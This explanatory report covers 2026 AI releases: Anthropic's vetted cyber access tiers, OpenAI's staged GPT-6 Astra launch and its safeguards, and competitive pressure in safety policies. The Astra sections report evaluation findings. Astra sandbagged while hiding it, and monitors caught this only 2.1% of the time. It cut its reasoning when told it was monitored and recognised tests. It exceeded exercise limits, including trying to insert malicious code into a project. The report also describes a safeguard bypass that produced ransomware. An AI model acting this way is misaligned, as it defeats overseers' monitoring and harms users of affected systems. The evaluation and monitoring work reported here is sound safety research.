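Anthropic does not list the programme's conditions on its page for Mythos 5.2, but cybersecurity checks would be a poor fit for biological research. A penetration tester can show that a system's owner authorised an attack, whereas a virus has no owner who can give permission. If the work goes wrong, the harm to people also cannot be fixed with a software patch. The important evidence is about the laboratory, including who can enter it, how it handles dangerous material and who reviews its experiments.

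A company might check this as OpenAI does, by considering an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as its intended research, according to OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*. Only selected institutions with a service agreement can join, so independent biologists have no route like the one Anthropic gives independent bug hunters. This is reasonable because a laboratory's safety is hard to judge from one person's ID.

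### What applicants have reported

The detailed accounts from applicants describe the older scheme. In April, Helton (2026) described in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how the safeguards blocked a question to Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The refusal surprised Helton. Attackers do hide commands in such scripts, but many programmers use them for ordinary reasons.

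Anthropic approved Helton's application within a few days and warned that ransomware was still prohibited. Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware when Helton asked. Helton concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust" and that the ban was more of a suggestion than a security control. But Helton had a legitimate reason to apply, so the ransomware is evidence against the classifiers rather than the vetting. Helton did not report trying the same request before approval, so it isn't clear that joining the programme made a difference.

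Helton compared the scheme to the rules that make banks identify their customers, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely. The comparison fits the new tiers better than the old scheme, which gave everyone the same access. Helton also wondered whether Anthropic wanted legal protection in case a criminal used Claude. A bank can't excuse itself by ignoring what its customers do, and courts might hold AI companies to a similar standard.

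Liu applied when Anthropic announced the new model, and wrote in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the programme was similar to OpenAI's. Andre Boyle, a security researcher, called it broken in a post listed as PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program*. The October changes gave offensive testers their own tier, which addresses one likely source of frustration, but delays in that tier suggest that Anthropic underestimated how many would apply.

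### What Anthropic leaves to its own judgement

The published evidence lists make the programme more predictable than Glasswing was, but an applicant who provides everything on them can still be rejected. Anthropic states that matching a description "doesn't guarantee approval". A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so when the evidence is stronger or something else has changed. Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

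In October, Anthropic listed some reasons it might refuse an organisation. It considered whether the organisation's main business was defensive, whether it might pass the capabilities on, and whether someone could force it to give up access. The last concern could count against an honest company if its government can seize control of its systems. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By December it had removed this list from the help page, so new applicants know less about why they might be refused.

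The program is cautious about such customers but does not exclude governments. Its evidence rules include a category for government red teams, and Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government". On its help page, the company does not name the agencies involved, or say what they examine or whether they can veto an applicant. Glasswing's members did not need new approval for the models available in October, but they may need it for later ones.

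Anthropic mentions no such government review for the other two tiers. A British bank that was still waiting for Mythos in July can therefore apply for Defense Access and, if Anthropic approves it, search its own code without the US government's agreement. To use the model to attack the systems that move money between banks, it will probably need Specialized Access, and the US government will take part in that decision.

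## GPT-6 Astra's delayed and staged release

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened the model's safeguards. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Some Daybreak organisations got access first, on 3 September, and most paying users had it the next day.

### From the first warning to paying users

OpenAI had slowed Astra's training before it knew how capable the model was. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to isolate its systems and add monitoring. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

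OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and planned for government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

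On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for a future version of Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating, judged the safeguards good enough for a release and said the model would be available "soon".

Two days later, selected Daybreak organisations got access. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI said that ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and customers of its API and Amazon's cloud would follow "over the coming days".

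OpenAI began widening access on 4 September. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, were getting the model that day. According to Notebookcheck, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, announced the same day that Plus subscribers had it too. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026), dated the Plus release to 5 September, but the article was published early that morning in China, when it was still 4 September in the United States.

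Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode. In ordinary chat, they still had GPT-5.6 Sol, and using Astra there required a Pro plan.

### What the Critical threshold requires

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human involved. Hardened systems are ones with strong defences. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a broad goal.

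The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also requires safeguards during development, even while only OpenAI's own staff can use the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leaders then decided. The standard has no numerical threshold, so the decision depended on the judgement of OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model.

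### How OpenAI tested Astra

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, using 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable code, the patch that fixed it, a short description and debugging tools, but no example of an attack. Models earn credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model gets full marks for a flaw if it completes the last step in any of five attempts.

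Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The company suspected that memorization had helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used it instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized from its training data. OpenAI ran Astra with Daybreak Blue access for this test, so the result measures the model's ability rather than what an ordinary subscriber could get from it.

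The most important evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise Astra but could not suggest ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had a complete attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the test build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took 12 more hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw that gave an ordinary user complete control of a hardened operating system.

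The system card also compares the two models on other tests. Irregular ran the last two in this table.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function without their source code (best of four trials) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 components like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
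| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks (10 scenarios, solved at least once) | 6 | 9 |

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which gives no credit for partial progress. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is therefore a poor guide to how often it succeeds at harder tasks.

The results fit the threshold's wording fairly well. Astra built a complete browser attack by itself, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not managed. But one browser and one operating system are limited evidence for a claim about "many" systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's Elite category. OpenAI's longer runs and helper agents may explain why its own experts saw Astra do more. Applying the rating on incomplete evidence was the cautious choice, because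 OpenAI then had to do extra work before it could sell the model.

### Protections inside the company

OpenAI planned for the dangers that criminals might use Astra to attack others and that Astra might break into a system nobody had asked it to attack. The second danger can arise before a model has any customers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

The company encrypted Astra's checkpoints (copies of its weights saved during training) and limited who could access them. It isolated risky work from the internet and from its other systems. Automated monitors reviewed all of Astra's work with tools, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The monitors could alert staff, who could stop the work.

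OpenAI also required a new Astra model to pass alignment tests, and then go through a period of restricted use, before it became generally available to employees as a coding agent. The tests check whether a model stays within its instructions.

### Protections for users

Astra's training is one layer of protection. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts on cyber topics, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI generated the attempts by attacking its earlier models.

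Misuse classifiers then check the conversation. A fast classifier looks for cyber and biology topics and passes anything relevant to a slower model, which can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also watches Astra's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer and pauses the output while another system checks it. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can make Astra refuse more dual-use requests and can look for patterns across several conversations.

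In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards that apply to ordinary users, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. But the first Daybreak organisations received Astra with its full safeguards on 3 September, the same version that subscribers got a day later. At the start, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

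OpenAI added a separate monitor for actions that the user did not intend, such as deleting data or sending it somewhere without permission. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and continue, but through the API, the task stops.

The monitor runs alongside Astra and does not approve each step in advance, so a harmful action can take place before it reacts. Some API requests carry nothing that links them into one conversation, and for these the monitor can alert the customer but cannot pause the work. OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt harmless tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

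### The risks OpenAI said remained

OpenAI thought any model of this kind would probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly to find. Its own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them. One part of these searches used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

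More worryingly, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), listed among the most important facts about the release. Astra writes down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could leave out reasoning that would reveal misbehavior.

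OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on coding tasks and hide that it was doing so. The first layer of the company's monitoring system caught this 2.1% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that secretly underperformed. This also matters for the safety ratings, which depend on models trying their best in tests.

These failures happened because OpenAI had asked for them. When OpenAI did not ask for failures, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a forbidden-target test like the one OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Cyber, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73.

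In a less reassuring test, OpenAI told Astra to attack the forbidden target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack, so the danger is greatest when the actions involved in misbehaviour look innocent.

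### Complaints about the staged launch

OpenAI promoted Astra heavily on a day when most of its customers could not use it. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called Astra a "generational leap" that people might later see as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

Pro subscribers were especially annoyed, because they were used to getting new models first. 鲍 reported in *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that complaints quickly filled the replies to OpenAI employees' launch posts. Within hours, Sam Altman apologised for the "messy rollout", according to The Verge's *Sam Altman apologizes for ‘messy’ GPT-6 Astra rollout*. He said OpenAI was doing all it could to give everyone access soon. He hoped users would have the model by the weekend but would not promise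 it.

OpenAI also offered to compensate paying users with one reset of their usage limit for each day they waited from 4 September, IT之家 reported. Most waited only a short time, so they were due few resets.

People complained, reasonably, about the order of access and the lack of a release date. The web design firm ZURB argued that a company that stages a release still owes its paying users a date. OpenAI could have avoided much of the anger by announcing the 4 September date in advance, but Altman's refusal to commit to a date suggests that the company did not yet know it.

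### Why OpenAI released Astra when it did

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and two days before Astra came out. OpenAI then set the same API price as Anthropic, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, called the model "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor".

OpenAI gave only safety reasons for the timing. It said it had delayed Astra to strengthen and test its protections, and was releasing the model because they were now sufficient. OpenAI did not mention a competitor in its safety posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September. Any claim that Fable 5.1 or angry customers changed the release date is inferred from the order of events.

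Safety concerns explain the delay well. OpenAI published its reasons while it was still holding the model back, and it lost training time as well as sales because of the controls it described. It also waited through August while Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, so it did not always match its rival immediately.

Safety work is a weaker explanation for the exact date, because some of it was unfinished. On 1 September, OpenAI was still testing its safeguards with a new round of attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. AISI did not have time to test how well monitors could follow Astra through long tasks. OpenAI's framework would have allowed it to wait for more of this evidence.

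Competition may explain why it did not. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals and was trying to recover from the Hugging Face embarrassment. This is an analyst's interpretation, but it is plausible. Fable 5.1 itself is much less likely to have caused the launch. OpenAI had called Astra an upcoming model on 7 August, and it probably could not have arranged the outside tests in the two days after Anthropic's announcement. At most, Fable 5.1 brought the date forward by a few days. Anthropic might equally have hurried to launch before Astra, since OpenAI had been talking about the model for weeks.

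Customer demand best explains the speed of the last step. Altman could not promise access by the weekend, but a day later even subscribers to the $20 Plus plan had it. OpenAI had always said the wait would last only days, so customers' complaints cannot have shortened it by much. But Altman wrote as if OpenAI were trying to open access as fast as possible, and he mentioned no safety result that it was waiting for. A shortage of computing power or a technical fault would fit his uncertainty better than a planned safety check.

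9to5Mac noted that OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June in a similar way. That preview lasted 13 days and followed a government request, but *Path to Astra* does not mention a request for the new model. Astra's preview lasted only one day, although it is the more dangerous model. Safeguards had improved since June, which may justify the shorter preview, but one day is too short to reveal misuse that attackers spread over a week.

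### Whether the safeguards justified the release

The outside testers examined parts of the problem, and the findings OpenAI published do not include a verdict from them on whether to release Astra. Most of their results support the claim that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful biology requests in its test, compared with 66.2% for Sol. The protected version also refused slightly more harmless requests than Sol did.

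AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was fake, and AISI could not yet tell whether it would act the same way in a real one. Even a rate of 2 in 500 matters for a model with millions of users, who will give it many badly written instructions.

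AISI also estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed.

Apollo found very little deception. In one task Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. This weakens OpenAI's case for release, which relied on good behaviour in tests to offset the loss in monitoring.

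Independent critics focused on the same decline in monitoring. 鲍 reported that safety advocates found it especially worrying because such monitoring had revealed key details of the Hugging Face break-in. ZURB quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, as saying that hidden reasoning of the kind he saw in Astra might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The market analysis *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) also contrasted the decline in monitoring with Astra's strong scores.

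OpenAI's case is strongest on deliberate misuse by ordinary subscribers. Astra refuses most of their attempts, several other safeguards back up its refusals, and paid attackers failed to get past them. The case is weaker on Astra's own conduct, because the company released a model it could monitor less well and relied on tests that the model often recognised as tests. Vetting customers would not have helped much with that problem, but a longer period of internal use might have.

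There is little public evidence from Astra's use since then. OpenAI revised its system card several times in September. It added repeat tests, in which Astra again left the forbidden target alone, and stressed that finding no failures in tests does not prove a model reliable. In the listed revisions, OpenAI does not report how often customers misused Astra or how often the new monitor stopped it. On 29 September, the company added a section on Dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. These agents act for long periods with less supervision, which makes the monitor's record more important.

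Security teams have waited longest for the access OpenAI promised them. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue customers would get access after the first testers, but those with only Blue approval were still waiting in December.

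## How a rival's release affects the decision to hold back

OpenAI gave only safety reasons for the timing of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can only guess whether Fable 5.1 led it to release the model sooner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are more open about competition in their published safety policies, where each describes how another developer's behaviour may change the requirements it sets for itself.

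### What the safety policies allow

OpenAI has the most detailed rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and conclude that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

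OpenAI can also take competitors into account without meeting those conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. If that baseline is high, the group could recommend a release that it would otherwise have delayed. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it would not have to announce that it had lowered its standard, because the written standard would be unchanged.

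These rules may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still used the existing version when it rated Astra on 1 September.

Google explains the reasoning behind such clauses most directly. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them when it decides whether a release is acceptably safe. If similar models have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI, Google does not require itself to announce that it has relied on a competitor's release or to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

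Google lists rivals' releases as a consideration for misuse safeguards, but not for safeguards on models that might automate AI research or act against their developers' wishes. The distinction makes sense because a criminal who cannot use one company's model can turn to another. A model that might misbehave on its own adds danger even if many others are already on sale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three promises about how the company will respond to competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures,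 and will delay if it has to. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development or release.

One careless competitor close behind Anthropic can free it from both promises to delay, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the promise about a clear lead will seldom apply. Anthropic also ties the term "highly capable" to a model's ability to automate or greatly speed up research, so neither promise would cover a model that was dangerous only because it was good at hacking.

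The two companies also treat uncertainty about competitors in opposite ways. OpenAI may invoke its clause only after confirming that a competitor has released a dangerous model, so it must keep its safeguards while it is unsure. Anthropic has committed to delay only when it has strong evidence about its competitors. Without that evidence it may go ahead, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

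### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier promise was much firmer. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but until it revised them, it was supposed to pause even if no other developer did.

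Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. According to Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

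Anthropic explains this reasoning more fully in the policy, arguing that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone might be better off if all the companies waited, but a company that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage and changes little. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

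The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a forecast. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a firm promise because keeping it might become harmful later. If a company drops a commitment when competition intensifies, outsiders have less reason to rely on its other commitments. But few people would have believed that Anthropic would stop training for years while its competitors continued, so the promise offered little protection.

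Kaplan's reason also applies better to training than to release. A company that stops training falls behind, but one that withholds a finished model can still use it for its own research and sell it to vetted customers. On 2 April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Five days later it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, although the policy did not require this. The February change therefore removed an obligation to hold back but did not, at least at first, make Anthropic less willing to do so.

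### Whether a second release adds less danger

The marginal-risk argument starts from the fact that attackers can choose among models. If one company already sells a model that can write exploits, a second company gives attackers little they lack by releasing an equally good one. Withholding it would deprive honest customers of a useful tool and lose the second company money.

A rival's release is a stronger reason to stop holding back a model when the rival's model is unprotected and permanently available. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and nobody can take back the copies that people have downloaded. A hosted model can become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for more than two weeks in June. A company that released its own model because Fable 5 was on sale would have lost that justification when Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch.

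It is also hard to show that two models are equally dangerous. In April, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in one simulated attack, but Epoch AI estimated from a broader set of tests that Mythos Preview was about four months ahead. If Anthropic had wanted to release Mythos Preview to everyone then, it could have cited the simulated attack to argue that the release would add little danger, and a critic could have cited Epoch AI's estimate in response.

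Safeguards matter as much as capability. If the first company blocks nearly all dangerous requests, attackers mostly cannot use its model's dangerous abilities. A second company that releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards would then add a great deal of danger, which a comparison of test scores alone would not show. Google allows for this by applying its argument to models with "few mitigations", and OpenAI does so by requiring its safeguards to stay stronger than the competitor's.

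Even a second release with equally good safeguards can add substantial risk, because attackers need to beat only one company's defences. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a serious jailbreak in any given company's model. If the jailbreaks are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 19% with two models on sale and 27% with three. The second release adds nine percentage points, almost as much as the first. The real increase would be smaller if the same jailbreak tended to work on several models. If the first model had no safeguards, the second release would add almost nothing, because attackers would already have what they wanted.

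More suppliers also make monitoring harder. If Anthropic bans an attacker, they can open an account with OpenAI. A more careful attacker can split a plan between Claude and GPT. The new systems for checking customers' stored records would not catch this, because each company looks only at requests to its own models.

The argument that a release adds little risk because a rival already offers a similar model is weakest when each company cites the other. One company releases a model because its competitor has a similar one, and the competitor then relaxes its safeguards because the first company's model is available. Each step may add only a little danger, but together they may add much more than either company would have accepted. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the policies of 12 companies and warned that measuring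 risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. They also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a limit, it's hard to tell when the combined risk is too high.

OpenAI's conditions would stop this spiral between two companies that both followed them. Only the company with the stronger safeguards could relax them, and they would have to remain stronger than the other company's. But the conditions give much less protection once a third developer publishes a model with no enforceable safeguards, because almost any safeguards are stronger than none. OpenAI would then depend on its other test, which is whether relaxing its rules would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

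A release can also change what competitors do next by showing them that a product is possible and that customers will pay for it. This may attract investment and new developers. A company that says "someone else would have released this anyway" may be right about one product and still have helped the next one arrive sooner.

### A simple model of the race

The marginal-risk argument concerns a release that has already happened, but companies also have to consider releases they expect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team whose skill minus its precautions is highest. The winner's precautions then determine the chance of avoiding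 a disaster that would hurt everyone.

A team that cared only about safety would take every precaution, but each team would also rather win than lose. "Racing to the Precipice" calls the strength of this preference enmity. A team that loses nothing when a competitor wins safely has no reason to cut corners. The incentive to cut them is strongest when a team regards a competitor's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

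In an example with invented figures, the company North is 20 points more skilled than its rival, South. Each point of precautions slows a company by one point and lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, so 100 points make the winner's AI completely safe. Each company values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's safe victory at 50 and a disaster at zero.

Suppose North takes all 100 points of precautions. South can then win by taking 79 points, which gives it a 79% chance of a result worth 100, or 79 on average. If South let North win, it would get only 50. So South takes fewer precautions than North, and North has to cut its own to stay ahead.

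The undercutting stops when North takes 40 points of precautions. South could then win only by taking fewer than 20 points, and winning that way would be worth less than 20 to it on average. Letting North win is worth 20 on average, because it gives South a 40% chance of a result worth 50. South therefore gains nothing by cutting further, and North wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

Both companies would have done better if they had agreed on full precautions. North would still have won, with a result worth 100 instead of 40, and South's result would have been worth 50 instead of 20. They fell short of this because each had to account for what its rival would do if it slowed down, not because either was reckless or mistaken about the danger.

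A larger lead makes the leader safer. If North were 50 points ahead, it could take full precautions and South would gain nothing by undercutting it. Anthropic's promise to delay when it clearly leads, and to stop delaying when it loses that lead, follows the same logic. More hostility makes the leader less safe. If South valued North's safe victory at zero, North could take only 20 points of precautions, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

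Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. AI companies learn a lot about each other because they publish test scores with each model and outside institutes compare them.

The model leaves out much of what happened in 2026. It assumes a single finish line and one winner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI release new AI models every few weeks or months and can both sell them. A company that launches a month late loses some sales but does not lose the race. It may also lose customers if it launches too early and its AI system causes harm. The model explains why companies that fear a disaster may still hurry, but it cannot show how much they hurried in any particular case.

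### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back and used it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and it quickly attracted a huge audience. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which the company published that month, says it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

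Anthropic had held back its model because it worried that showing what the model could do would speed up the race. That reason mostly disappeared once OpenAI had shown the public something similar. This is an early use of the marginal-risk argument by a company that had actually held back.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude did not keep chatbots from the public for long, and it may even have contributed to the rush to release them. In The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Hao and Warzel (2023) reported that a rumour about an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before its leaders decided to launch ChatGPT. If the rumour influenced them, OpenAI hurried to beat a release that Anthropic was postponing. Secrecy would have made this mistake easier, since OpenAI could learn that Claude existed without knowing what Anthropic planned to do with it.

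The case supports the claim that a competitor's release pushes a company to release sooner, but it is weak evidence about later decisions. The models of 2022 could not break into a company network, and Anthropic had no classifiers or vetting programme comparable to those it built later. It was then choosing between using a model for research and launching it publicly, but by 2026 it could also sell a model to selected customers.

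### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. He said the company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches. Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, remained on sale because the pause applied to new models.

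Amodei separately announced that Anthropic would begin training its next-generation model at least six weeks later than planned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

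Anthropic paused the general release of finished or nearly finished models that outsiders might misuse, and separately delayed the start of training for another model by six weeks. It could end either one without ending the other. It had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. News coverage often merged the pause with the training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented the six weeks as a delay to a release, but in the passage Johnson quoted, Amodei tied the release pause to improvements in the classifiers and gave no number of weeks. CNN's report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), correctly described the pause as one on general release.

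The release pause is good evidence that a competitor's release does not always push a company to launch as soon as it can. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 Astra, and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Anthropic still held back its next model and accepted what Amodei called "costly delays".

Anthropic could comfortably wait because Fable 5.2 was new and the company was not losing customers to a much better product. The models it held back were also presumably more capable than those it and its competitors were selling, so the marginal-risk argument did not yet apply to them. Waiting would be harder if OpenAI released a clearly stronger model while Anthropic's classifiers still fell short. Anthropic relaxed its data retention rule in September, after OpenAI had promised customers better terms, so competitive pressure can affect its decisions.

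The pause also would not have to keep new models from everyone. Amodei wrote of "general release", so Anthropic could still give a model to vetted security teams, as it did with Mythos Preview. The pause would then mainly affect ordinary customers, while the company kept some of the revenue and the defensive benefits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepted that competition can drive standards down, but argued that a "Race to the Top" can counteract this. For example, Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei said those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few candidates had mentioned it. He thought customers and the media could have the same effect.

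If this is right, a company that holds back may lead its competitors to hold back too. But Amodei admitted that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He rejected a complete halt to AI development, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He proposed laws requiring all the leading companies to slow down when their safeguards were not ready. In the race model, such laws would let North take full precautions without worrying that South would take fewer to get ahead.

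### How investors, critics and OpenAI responded

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq earlier that month, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors who expected the delays to leave Anthropic behind its rivals would normally have sold. Those who bought may have thought that a few weeks mattered little, or that a more careful company was less likely to face a disaster or harsh regulation. Some may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased models were very powerful.

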